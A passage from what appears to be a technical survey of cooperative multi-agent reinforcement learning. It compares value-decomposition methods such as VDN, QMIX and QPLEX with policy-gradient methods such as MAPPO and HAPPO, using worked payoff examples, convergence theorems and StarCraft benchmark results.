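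This kind of credit assignment cannot change which action an agent prefers, however, because it subtracts the same amount from the value of each of the agent's actions. In a one-shot game, a separate learner with the same data would rank its actions in the same order. The only difference is that the values of $n$ separate learners would sum, on average, to $n$ times the team's reward. Learning the values as a sum corrects the size of the team value but does not fix relative overgeneralisation.

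The formula also depends on both assumptions. If the agents' choices in the data are correlated, or if some agents cannot work out the state, one round of fitting can be as hard as a general least-squares problem, which has no known solution as simple as this formula.

### A task on which the values grow without limit

With an ordinary table of joint values, each round of fitting shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the values converge. Wang and colleagues used a task with two agents, two actions and two states to show that sums of per-agent values lack this property.

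The two actions are "push" and "rest". In the first state, the team earns 1 if both agents push and nothing otherwise. The team stays in this state unless both rest, which sends it to a state where it never earns anything again. The best plan is for both to push forever, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Let $V$ be the current estimate for the best joint action in the first state. The estimate for the dead end shrinks to 0, so the targets soon become:

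| | Agent 2 pushes | Agent 2 rests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pushes | $1 + \gamma V$ | $\gamma V$ |
| Agent 1 rests | $\gamma V$ | 0 |

With uniform data, the average target is $\tfrac12 + \gamma V$ for an agent that pushes and $\tfrac14(1 + 3\gamma V)$ overall. The new estimate for both pushing is therefore

$$V_{\text{new}} = 2\big(\tfrac12 + \gamma V\big) - \tfrac14\big(1 + 3\gamma V\big) = \tfrac34 + \tfrac54\gamma V.$$

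If $\gamma$ is greater than 4/5, the multiplier $\tfrac54\gamma$ is greater than 1 and the estimate grows without bound. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting value of 0, the estimate exceeds the true value of 100 in round 17 and exceeds 130,000 by round 50. The error comes from the bottom-right cell, where both agents rest. A sum of individual values cannot represent a loss that occurs only in that cell, so it spreads the loss over both agents' values and overestimates the opposite corner. The next round then uses this overestimate as the future value.

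Wang and colleagues proved that the values diverge from any starting point, and the values also diverged when they trained a VDN network on the task. The agents in this example still prefer to push, which is the correct action. In a longer task, the divergence could do more damage, because an agent deciding whether to enter this state would be comparing a hugely inflated value with realistic ones.

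### What changes when the team collects its own data

Now suppose that the agents collect new data in every round with the policy they have just learned. Each takes its preferred action most of the time and a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. If both prefer to push, each rests with probability $\varepsilon/2$, and the same calculation gives

$$V_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\Big) + \gamma\Big(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\Big) V.$$

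With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier stays below 1 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 20%. At 1% random actions, the estimate settles at 100.2, very close to the true value. At 10%, it settles at about 133, a third too high. Wang and colleagues' learning curves were also stable at both settings. The bottom-right cell has the same target as before, but the cell hardly ever appears in the data.

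Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough and the task has a single optimal policy, then at least one sum is unchanged by another round of training and makes the agents act optimally. The proof considers the set of all sums that rank the optimal joint action first and value it nearly correctly. With nearly greedy data, a round of training maps each of these sums to another in the set. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a suitable region into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so training leaves at least one of these sums unchanged.

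This is a local result. A team that already plays optimally, with roughly correct values, will keep playing optimally. The proof does not show that a team starting from random weights will ever reach optimal play, or rule out other fixed points with worse policies.

The proof also holds only when agents explore very rarely. Its explicit bound on the exploration rate shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. For the 3-by-3 game, it allows about 0.04% random actions. For five agents with twelve actions each and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows fewer than one in a trillion if the best joint action beats the next best by no more than the largest possible reward. Real systems typically use 5%. The bound is probably much lower than necessary, as the 3-by-3 game will show, but the theorem alone does not explain why VDN works at the exploration rates people use.

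Recent work on single-agent learning also supports this view. A sum of tables is a special case of linear Q-learning, which estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features and which researchers long believed could diverge. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that the values stay bounded, and gives a rate at which they approach a bounded set, when the data come from a suitably randomised version of the current policy. This policy favours actions with higher estimates but keeps some exploration, and it adjusts how strongly it favours them as the weights grow. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives further convergence results and recommends starting from this adjustment in any search for other stable ways of collecting data. However, bounded values can be inaccurate, and neither result shows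 that the agent learns a good policy.

### Two habits that sustain themselves

The 3-by-3 game shows how much can depend on where a team starts. Suppose an agent's teammate plays A with probability $p$. Playing A then earns

$$8p - 12(1-p) = 20p - 12$$

on average, while playing B or C earns $-12p$. A is better if $32p > 12$, which is the 37.5% threshold from the previous section.

With 10% random actions spread evenly over the three options, a teammate that prefers A plays it 93% of the time, and one that prefers B plays A only 3% of the time. Both habits therefore sustain themselves. If the team favours A, its data make A look good, and if it favours B, its data make A look terrible. The exact fits are:

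| Joint action | True reward | Fit to uniform data | Fit when both favour A | Fit when both favour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.22 | 7.86 | −21.90 |
| Exactly one plays A | −12 | −4.89 | −10.01 | −10.97 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.56 | −27.88 | −0.04 |

In the last two columns, the sum is nearly correct for the joint action the team usually takes and badly wrong for those it seldom tries. The team that favours A plays perfectly despite its poor model of the game. The team that favours B has an equally poor model, and nothing in its data indicates that it is missing a reward of 8.

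More exploration doesn't help here. A teammate that prefers B plays A at most a third of the time, even if all its actions are random, so the bad habit persists under any amount of uniform exploration. Once more than about 94% of actions are random, the good habit breaks down and only the bad one remains.

*Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in trained networks. Its game is the same except that the team earns 6 instead of 0 when both agents play C. With 20% random actions, the paper's calculation predicts two stable outcomes, one where the team plays (A,A) and values it at 7.40, and one where it plays (C,C) and values it at 5.75. Trained VDN networks reached values of 7.38 and 5.75, and networks with monotone mixing reached 7.39 and 5.72. The agreement for monotone mixing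 is less general than it looks, because the derivation treats the mixing network as a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the state. QMIX can represent more functions than such a sum, although on StarCraft maps it learned something close to one.

They also found that, using sums with 40% random actions, about 35% of runs in one of their games reached the best outcome and 65% a worse one. When more than 85.7% of actions were random, only one outcome remained. In the game with payoffs of 8 and 6, the habit of playing A stops sustaining itself at exactly this rate, so the remaining outcome is the worse one.

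For tasks with several steps, a habit also affects which situations the agents meet and the rewards they expect later. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) tests a habit in such tasks by computing each agent's action values when every agent follows the habit apart from occasional random actions. The habit is self-consistent if the habitual action has the highest value for every agent in every observation. The test applies to agents with separate value functions rather than a summed team value, so it covers independent Q-learning but not VDN.

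### Changing what the team tries

If poor data cause the failure, better data should fix it without a new mixing network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by giving each agent a second network that estimates how well an action can turn out when the teammates cooperate. The estimates rise freely when a return is better than expected but fall only slowly, or not at all, when it is worse. When an agent explores, it samples its action from a distribution that favours high estimates, instead of uniformly. Otherwise, its ordinary network chooses the action.

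In the 3-by-3 game, Zhang and colleagues let the agents explore at every step. VDN with uniform exploration again ranked (A,A) last. VDN with optimistic exploration ranked it first, with a value of 7.8. It also valued the joint actions without A at about −8, though their true reward is 0. The value function was a plain sum in both cases. This is the cleanest evidence for the view, because in a one-shot game the exploration method changes only how often each joint action appears in VDN's training data.

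The results on larger tasks are good but harder to interpret. In a hunting game with a reward of 10 for a joint capture and a penalty of 4 for a lone attempt, VDN and QMIX failed with ordinary exploration but learned to hunt with optimistic exploration. Adding noise to the value estimates or rewarding curiosity did not help QMIX, which learned to do nothing. On six StarCraft maps, optimistic QMIX won at least about as often as QTRAN and two versions of Weighted QMIX, and learned faster. But the optimistic versions also compute their targets with an extra joint network that has no IGM restriction, so better exploration may not account for the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues also extended the period of heavy exploration to a million steps, compared with 50,000 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. VDN and QMIX performed poorly with this longer schedule, which may explain some of the gap.

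If rewards are partly random, an optimistic estimate, which mostly moves upwards, will make a lucky action look like a good one. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof concerns the highest return an action can bring, which is the right quantity only when chance doesn't affect the return.

Wan and colleagues change the training data more directly. Their method keeps a separate memory of episodes that went better than expected under the team's current policy and replays them more often. For joint actions that look worse than the current choice, it also replaces the training target with a value somewhat below that of the current choice, so the network no longer has to fit a payoff of −12 accurately. The method found the best joint action in games with up to four agents and twelve actions per agent, and agents trained with it learned to hunt at all three penalties they tried.

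QPLEX failed at all three penalties, even though its mixing network can represent the right values. In the larger one-shot games, the errors of QPLEX and QTRAN did not fall during the training time allowed. An architecture that can represent the solution may still fail to learn it from the data it is trained on.

### Global convergence for IGM functions, and its price

The theory nonetheless contains a much stronger guarantee for networks like QPLEX. Wang and colleagues proved that if the permitted functions are all those that satisfy IGM, fitted Q-iteration converges to the optimal joint value function from any starting point. The data may come from any policy that tries everything, including a uniformly random one. The theorem has three main assumptions:

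- Each agent can work out the full state from its latest observation, although different agents may see it through different noise.
- Every joint action has a positive probability in every situation in the data.
- Each round finds the exact minimum of the squared error, with enough data to determine it.

The proof sets $Q^{tot}$ equal to an arbitrary table of targets, then gives each agent a value of 1 for its part in the best joint action and 0 for every other action. The agents' highest-valued actions then form the best joint action, so IGM holds with zero fitting error. Each round therefore has the same effect as it would with an unrestricted table, and multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest error halves in at most 69 rounds.

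In the previous section, ties and missing information kept some joint value functions from satisfying IGM. Neither is a problem here, because the proof breaks ties in a fixed order and the first assumption gives every agent the full state. Wang and colleagues made that assumption because finding an optimal policy for a general Dec-POMDP with no time limit is undecidable, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to find one.

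However, the class can represent any joint value function, so the theorem involves no compression. The team value has a separate entry for every joint action in every state, and the data must cover all of them. The single big agent has the same problem, although here each agent's action is easy to read off at the end. The theorem shows that the IGM condition does not harm learning under these assumptions. It gives no reason to expect that a team will learn from fewer examples than the big agent would, and learning from fewer examples is the main practical reason for decomposing values.

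### StarCraft with fixed data

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the data matter for real networks. They trained VDN in the usual way on nine StarCraft maps and saved its entire experience, from early random play to the final policy, which came to 20,000 to 50,000 episodes per map. Final win rates ranged from 61.7% (five Marines against six) to 99.6% (two Stalkers against a stationary Spine Crawler). They then trained new VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX networks only on the saved experience. To match the theory, they added the full state to each agent's observations.

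QPLEX and QTRAN learned to play well from these data, but the new VDN networks did poorly. Giving VDN as many weights as QPLEX helped on some easy maps but made no fundamental difference on harder ones, so network size was not the main problem.

This result supports both views discussed so far. VDN, a simple sum, played well when it collected its own data but could not learn from a recording of that process, which suggests that its success depends on the interaction between its policy and its data. But when the data are fixed, the form of the mixing network makes a large difference. QTRAN performed well here, where a different team of agents did the exploring, which fits the QPLEX paper's suggestion that QTRAN usually does badly on StarCraft because its own agents collect poor data.

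The closed-form update does not fully explain VDN's failure here, because it assumes that the agents choose independently. A recording of many successive policies violates this assumption, even if the agents chose independently at each moment. For example, if both mostly played B early in training and mostly A later, their actions are strongly correlated across the recording.

Learning from fixed data can also make a team fail for reasons unrelated to sums. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) gives an example in which two agents each choose a number and the team's reward is the product. Suppose a record shows the first agent choosing a positive number and the second a negative one. If each agent improves its policy against the other's recorded choice, the first moves towards negative numbers and the second towards positive ones. They can end up with opposite signs again,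 and a negative reward. A team that was still playing would notice the poor result and correct it. *CODA* (2026) explains more generally that during live training, each change in the joint policy changes the data that the agents learn from next, while a fixed dataset stays the same. The 2024 paper chooses more carefully which recorded joint actions to learn from, and reports that this reduces the problem.

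## The view that well-tuned policy gradients are enough

Teams trained with policy gradients learn almost entirely from on-policy data, so they avoid the problems with old recorded data described in the previous section. They also need no mixing network, because each agent's policy chooses actions directly.

Most researchers still preferred Q-learning for teams, because it reuses old experience and they expected it to learn from fewer games. Several comparisons between 2020 and 2022 undermined this preference and led to the view that PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, does about as well as the specialised value architectures if its settings are carefully tuned.

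### Three ways to judge an action

Independent PPO (IPPO) is the simplest of these methods. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, describe a version that repeats the following steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies, and the algorithm records what each one observed and did and what the team earned.
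2. A critic estimates the future reward $V(o_t)$ from one agent's own observation $o_t$. The surprise at each step is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$, which is positive if things went better than the critic expected.
3. The advantage of the action at time $t$ is a weighted sum of the surprises that follow it, $\hat{A}_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, each further step counts about 6% less than the one before.
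4. The policy network makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
5. After a few passes over the data, the algorithm throws them away and collects new ones.

PPO's distinctive feature is a brake on the fourth step. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability. The policy maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

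where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 50%. Raising this to 60% improves the objective, but going further brings nothing more, so the update has no reason to continue.

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the subject of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), differs only in its central critic. This critic estimates the value of a situation without taking actions as input, so the number of joint actions doesn't affect it.

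Neither method tries to work out who earned the reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which does. Its central critic estimates the value of joint actions, and agent $i$'s advantage is

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The second term, the counterfactual baseline, is the value the team could have expected if the teammates had done exactly the same and agent $i$ had drawn its action afresh from its policy.

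In the Box Pushing example, one agent delivers a small box half the time for a reward of 1 while its partner wanders. COMA gives the first agent an advantage of 0.5 for delivering and −0.5 for not delivering. The partner's advantage is always 0, since the team would have earned the same whatever the partner did. If MAPPO's critic predicts a return of 0.5, both agents get an advantage of +0.5 after a delivery. Because the partner's undeserved credit goes to all of its actions equally, it averages out over many games, but it adds noise until then.

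*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on which action the agent took. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) splits the noise in an agent's update into parts due to the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action, and shows that a baseline of this kind reduces only the last part. The critic must also distinguish joint actions that differ only in one agent's choice, which gets harder as the team grows.

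### The comparisons that made the case

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO on 16 StarCraft maps. It clearly beat QMIX on three of the hardest, with median win rates of about 80% with six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, 60% with six units against eight, and 90% with eight mixed units against nine. This was surprising because IPPO does not use the global state during training, while QMIX depends on it.

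They also removed the clipping from both the policy and the critic, and performance was poor on all six maps they tried. Clipping slows learning, so they checked whether a lower learning rate would have the same effect, and it did not. They argue that clipping blocks the occasional drastic update that would suddenly change the environment for the other agents.

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They tested nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five training runs each, and tuned every algorithm on one task per environment. The largest gap appeared in a warehouse environment where robots earn reward only for completed deliveries. On the smallest map with four robots, MAPPO's best average return was 49.4 and IPPO's 31.8, compared with 0.8 for VDN and 0.3 for QMIX. The methods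 were much closer on StarCraft, and in a particle task where predators chase prey, QMIX outscored MAPPO, 31.2 to 18.5. COMA was among the weakest methods almost everywhere, which Papoudakis and colleagues attributed to very noisy advantage estimates.

Q-learning was at a large disadvantage in these results because the on-policy methods received ten times as many steps of experience, for example 40 million instead of four million in the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues consider this fair because on-policy training need not take longer if the simulator is fast. That is reasonable for someone limited mainly by computing time, but the comparison cannot show which kind of method learns more from the same experience.

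Yu and colleagues removed this handicap by giving QMIX as many samples as PPO on StarCraft and football, and by searching over settings as extensively for QMIX as for PPO. On StarCraft, MAPPO and IPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most of 23 maps. In six Google Research Football scenarios, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. In Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, MAPPO averaged 23.9 with two players and 23.0 with five, compared with 23.8 and 21.3 for VDN. The Hanabi runs used up to ten billion steps, so these scores reflect how well the methods eventually play more than how quickly they learn.

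### What "well-tuned" means

Yu and colleagues' settings for teams differ from the usual ones for a single agent. People who train one robot with PPO typically split each batch of data into 32 or 64 pieces and go through it tens of times. For teams, Yu and colleagues recommend leaving the batch whole and making at most ten passes through it on difficult tasks. When they split the batch into four pieces, MAPPO solved none of the StarCraft maps they had selected. They also recommend large batches, a clipping limit below 0.2, rescaled targets for the critic, and a critic that sees both global and agent-specific information.

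With fewer passes and tighter clipping, each agent changes less between batches. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is why the settings help, since every change in one agent changes the task for its teammates.

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) similarly tuned QMIX in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced its optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) with the faster Adam, computed targets from several steps of reward, kept the replay buffer small, widened the networks and lengthened the exploration period on hard maps. With the best settings for each map, QMIX's win rate rose from 0% to 100% on the battle of six against 24, from 0% to 93% on six against eight, and from 3% to 93% on eight against nine.

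Tuning an algorithm separately on each map overstates its performance, so Hu and colleagues also used two maps to search for a single set of hyperparameters. The last column below shows the results with that set, except that the six-against-eight map still had a longer exploration period. The other columns come from Yu and colleagues, and all numbers are median win rates in per cent.

| Battle | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX (Hu and colleagues) |
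|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 | 90 |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 75 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 | 100 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 | 84 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 100 |

Hu and colleagues did not run MAPPO or IPPO, and they warn that their version of the game makes their numbers hard to compare with earlier ones. Both groups with QMIX results in the table tuned the algorithm seriously and trained it for up to ten million steps, but on the battle of six against eight, one got 9% and the other 84%. This 75-point gap between two versions of QMIX is larger than nearly any gap between different algorithms in the table. The StarCraft evidence therefore supports the claim that tuned policy gradients are enough,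 but it does not show that they are better than tuned value decomposition.

Both recipes keep the training data close to the team's current behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that a buffer of 5,000 episodes gave more stable learning than one of 20,000, partly because a team's old experience goes out of date quickly. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO performs worse when it reuses a batch too often. Keeping the data current should help if the data matter as much as the previous section suggests.

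Newer comparisons cover more tasks but have not settled whether well-tuned policy gradients are enough. MAPPO beat QMIX at drone volleyball, as described earlier, but Papadopoulos and colleagues ranked QPLEX alongside MAPPO. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, MAPPO and IPPO performed strongly in most scenarios. Among the value-based methods, QMIX did better than independent Q-learning in several scenarios.

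*Quantum Frog* (2026) reports one of the clearest wins for MAPPO, in a small game where two frogs must both get through traffic. With one car on the road, both frogs succeeded in 75% of games under MAPPO and 43% under independent Q-learning. With six cars, the figures were 17% and 6.2%. However, independent Q-learning doesn't use value decomposition, so the gap may reflect the weakness of that baseline more than the strength of policy gradients.

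### When a central critic helps

IPPO gets good results, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that giving its critic the full state made those results substantially worse on several hard StarCraft maps. This raises a puzzle about MAPPO, because a critic that sees more should predict better.

Theory gives no reason to expect either central or local critics to be clearly better. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the choice as a tradeoff between bias (errors that persist on average) and variance (random scatter). A local critic must average over what its teammates do, so when they change their policies, its estimates are out of date until it has seen enough new games. A central critic has less of this bias but passes more variance on to the policy.

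Suppose that the large box in Box Pushing is worth 10 and that the partner helps to push it half the time. A local critic, which values only an agent's own action, gives "push" a value of 5. A central critic, which values joint actions, gives it 10 when the partner pushes and 0 when the partner does not. Both average 5, so the policy moves in the same direction on average, but the updates based on the central critic vary more. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the central critic's policy updates and the local critic's learning targets both become noisier as the team grows.

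Yu and colleagues nevertheless justify MAPPO's central critic by saying that it reduces variance. The two statements are compatible because they concern different uses of a critic. In the example, the critic's value for the joint action replaces the observed reward, so the update depends on the partner's choice. MAPPO's critic does not take the actions as input and serves mainly as a baseline. With more information about the situation, it can account for more of the variation in the rewards, which leaves less noise in the policy updates.

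A critic that takes only the current state as input is biased when agents have limited views. The team's expected return depends partly on what the agents remember, and they can reach the same state with different memories. The critic gives all these cases the same value, even when their expected returns differ.

Experiments suggest that a central critic helps most when agents need information they cannot see. In Papoudakis and colleagues' warehouse tasks, MAPPO beat IPPO by a large margin with four robots, which can block one another in narrow passages, but by a small one with two robots (21.2 to 20.2). In Hanabi, MAPPO and IPPO were level with two players, but MAPPO led 23.0 to 20.8 with five.

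The critic's input also matters. Yu and colleagues compared several inputs on StarCraft. Joining all the agents' observations into one list worked badly, especially with many agents. The game's global state worked better, but it lacks details such as which agent the critic is evaluating and which actions that agent can take, and results suffered on harder maps. Adding the agent's own observation fixed this, and removing duplicate information helped a little more on some maps. Missing details may well explain why the full-state critic did so badly for Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. They probably don't explain everything, since IPPO also beat MAPPO in three of the scenarios in *TABX*.

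### The permutation game

The case so far rests on scores, but *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu et al., 2022) offers a theoretical reason why policy gradients might do well. It starts from the permutation game, in which $n$ agents each pick a number from 1 to $n$ and earn 1 if all the numbers differ and 0 otherwise. With two agents, (1,2) and (2,1) earn 1, while (1,1) and (2,2) earn 0.

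No sum of individual values can express these rewards. In any such sum, the values of (1,2) and (2,1) add up to the same total as the values of (1,1) and (2,2), because each pair of joint actions includes each agent's two actions exactly once. The actual rewards total 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

Monotone mixing also fails. Suppose agent 1's individual value for action 1 is at least as high as its value for action 2. The team value of (1,1) must then be at least as high as that of (2,1), because agent 2's action is the same in both, but the rewards are 0 and 1. If agent 1 instead values action 2 more highly, the same argument applies to (2,2) and (1,2). Even QPLEX and every other method that satisfies IGM have this problem, because the two best joint actions tie, as in the Penalty Game.

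Separate policies avoid this difficulty. Agent 1 always picks 1, agent 2 always picks 2, and the team earns the maximum. The policies only need to produce one good joint action, so they don't have to represent the value of all four. They must differ, however, so agents that share one network need an input that distinguishes them, such as an identity number. Fu and colleagues also argue that policy gradients with separate policies will find such a solution, because the only stationary point that isn't optimal is where both agents choose at random, and noise in the updates pushes the team away from it.

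The theorem by Fu and colleagues shows only that value decomposition methods cannot represent the *rewards* of this game. These methods can still represent an optimal policy. A sum of per-agent values that ranks (1,2) highest is easy to write down, and agents that follow it play perfectly. *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), the group's popular summary, therefore overstates the result when it says that value decomposition methods "could not represent optimal policies" even in this game.

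As before, whether training finds such a sum depends on the data. With uniform data, the best fit is 0.5 for every joint action, which favors no action. But if agent 2 picks 2 in 70% of games, agent 1 earns 0.7 on average for picking 1 and 0.3 for picking 2, and a sum trained on these games will rank action 1 first. A policy gradient would learn from the same difference, so in the one-shot game policy gradients have no clear advantage over a sum that learns from its own team's play.

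The advantage could be real in longer tasks, where errors in the team value distort earlier decisions. Fu and colleagues tested this with Bridge, a grid game in which two agents must swap places across a bridge too narrow for both. One has to wait while the other crosses, and it doesn't matter which. Agents with separate policies reached the best possible score, −0.48, in all three runs, and so did agents that shared a network with an identity input. QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48.

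In Google Research Football, policy gradients beat CDS, a strong value-decomposition method, in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where two attackers pass and shoot, they scored 43% to 53% and CDS scored 84% to 87%. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO had scored 95% in that same scenario, so the loss may be another effect of settings. These results don't show that ties between equally good plans are the reason value decomposition falls behind in football or StarCraft, and Fu and colleagues present their theory as only a partial explanation.

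Separate policies have a limit too. They cannot play (1,2) half the time and (2,1) the other half, because agents that choose independently would then collide in half of all games. An auto-regressive policy removes this limit by letting the agents choose in turn, with each one seeing the choices already made. The probability of a joint action is then the product

$$\pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\;\pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2, a_1)\;\pi_3(a_3 \mid o_3, a_1, a_2)\;\cdots$$

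The auto-regressive form can express any joint policy. In the permutation game with four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. Auto-regressive policies learned to use all 24, while separate policies always settled on one. On a StarCraft map where two Marines fight one Zealot, auto-regressive Marines learned to stand still and take turns shooting. The Zealot kept turning towards whichever Marine had just fired and never reached either of them.

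However, agents must share their actions at every step, which breaks the rule that each acts only on its own observations. Training is also slower, particularly with many agents. If the only aim is a high score, a single good plan is enough, and this flexibility may not be worth the extra communication and training time.

### Updates that cannot make the team worse

IPPO and MAPPO update all agents at once, which can make the team do worse even when each agent's update would help if the others stayed the same. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba et al., 2023) gives a simple example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if their choices differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose both choose 0 in 90% of games. With such a partner, an agent earns 1.7 on average by choosing 1 and 0.2 by choosing 0. Both agents therefore switch to 1, and the team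 earns −1, the lowest possible payoff.

The cure is to let them update in turn. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base this on an identity they call advantage decomposition:

$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A^{j}(s, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}, a_j).$$

A joint action's gain over the team's current average equals the first agent's gain while the others behave as usual, plus the second agent's gain once the first agent's action is fixed, and so on. This holds in any cooperative task, even if the joint value function doesn't decompose.

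In Zhong and colleagues' example, the team currently averages 0.35. If agent 1 switches to action 1, the average rises to 1.7, a gain of 1.35. If agent 2 then chooses action 0, the team gets 2, a further gain of 0.3. If it chooses action 1, the team gets −1, a loss of 2.7. Agent 2 therefore chooses action 0, and the total gain is 1.65.

Kuba and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in which the agents update one after another in random order. Each agent maximises its expected gain, given the new policies of those before it, minus a penalty for changing its own policy. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes both the gain and the penalty zero, so the maximum is never negative. Kuba and colleagues proved that the team's return therefore never falls from one round to the next.

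The exact form is not practical. It needs the advantage of every joint action in every state, which again requires the exponential table, and the proof assumes that all agents see the full state. The penalty is also severe, with a weight of $4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in the task. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the weight is 39,600, so the agents can change their policies only very slightly in each round.

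Kuba and colleagues therefore built two approximations, neither of which keeps the strict guarantee. HATRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on the policy's average change over the states the team visits, while HAPPO uses PPO's clipping. In both, each agent reweights the recorded advantages by how much more or less likely its predecessors' recorded actions are under their new policies.

HATRPO and HAPPO were no better than MAPPO on three StarCraft maps, where every method won all its battles. On simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, both beat IPPO and MAPPO, and their lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO, which stays closer to the theory, usually did better than HAPPO. But in this comparison IPPO and MAPPO shared one policy network among all limbs, while HATRPO and HAPPO did not, so updating the agents in turn may be only part of the reason for the lead.

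### What the guarantees leave open

Even if the return never falls, it can stop rising before it reaches its maximum. Kuba and colleagues proved that the exact algorithm approaches Nash equilibria, which are joint policies that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy.

Similar results exist for simpler methods. A Markov potential game is a multi-step task with a single function, the potential, that rises or falls with an agent's return whenever only that agent changes its policy. A team with a shared reward is the simplest case, because the team's return is the potential. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents in such games converge to Nash equilibria when each follows its own policy gradient, even if they all update at the same time. Plain gradients can converge very slowly, however. *Independent Natural Policy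 Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that natural policy gradients, which measure each step by how much it changes the agents' behaviour, also converge to Nash equilibria in the limit if the steps are small enough.

An equilibrium may be far from the best a team can do. Suppose two agents earn 100 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 otherwise. Both playing B is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0, yet the team gets only 1% of what it could have. If the 100 were a million, the team would get only a millionth. None of the theorems above rules this out.

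A team is unlikely to get stuck in this game, because agents usually start by choosing at random and A is the better choice once the partner plays it in more than about 1% of games. Random starts do not help in the Penalty Game, because of relative overgeneralisation. Papoudakis and colleagues tested a version in which either good combination earns 10 at each step, joint safe play earns 2, and agents that aim for different good combinations receive a penalty $k$. Against a random partner, the safe action earns more on average whenever $k$ is below −8.

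Over 25 steps, the best possible return is 250 and safe play earns 50. With no penalty, all nine algorithms reached 250 or came very close to it. With penalties of −25, −50, −75 and −100, all nine, including IPPO, MAPPO, COMA, VDN and QMIX, ended at about 50.

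## The view that building in the team's symmetry explains success

QMIX and MAPPO learn in very different ways, but both usually control every member of a team with copies of one network. This suits many of the test tasks. The five Marines in the StarCraft example are interchangeable, so if two of them traded places and health, the battle would be the same. A shared network has to learn how to handle a given situation only once, rather than once for each Marine as separate networks would.

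On this view, facts about the team's symmetry explain much of the success. If the designer builds them into the networks, the policies and the critic have far less to learn, whichever algorithm trains them. The same is true of teams whose members interact in a known pattern, such as traffic lights that mainly affect the next junction.

### One network for all agents

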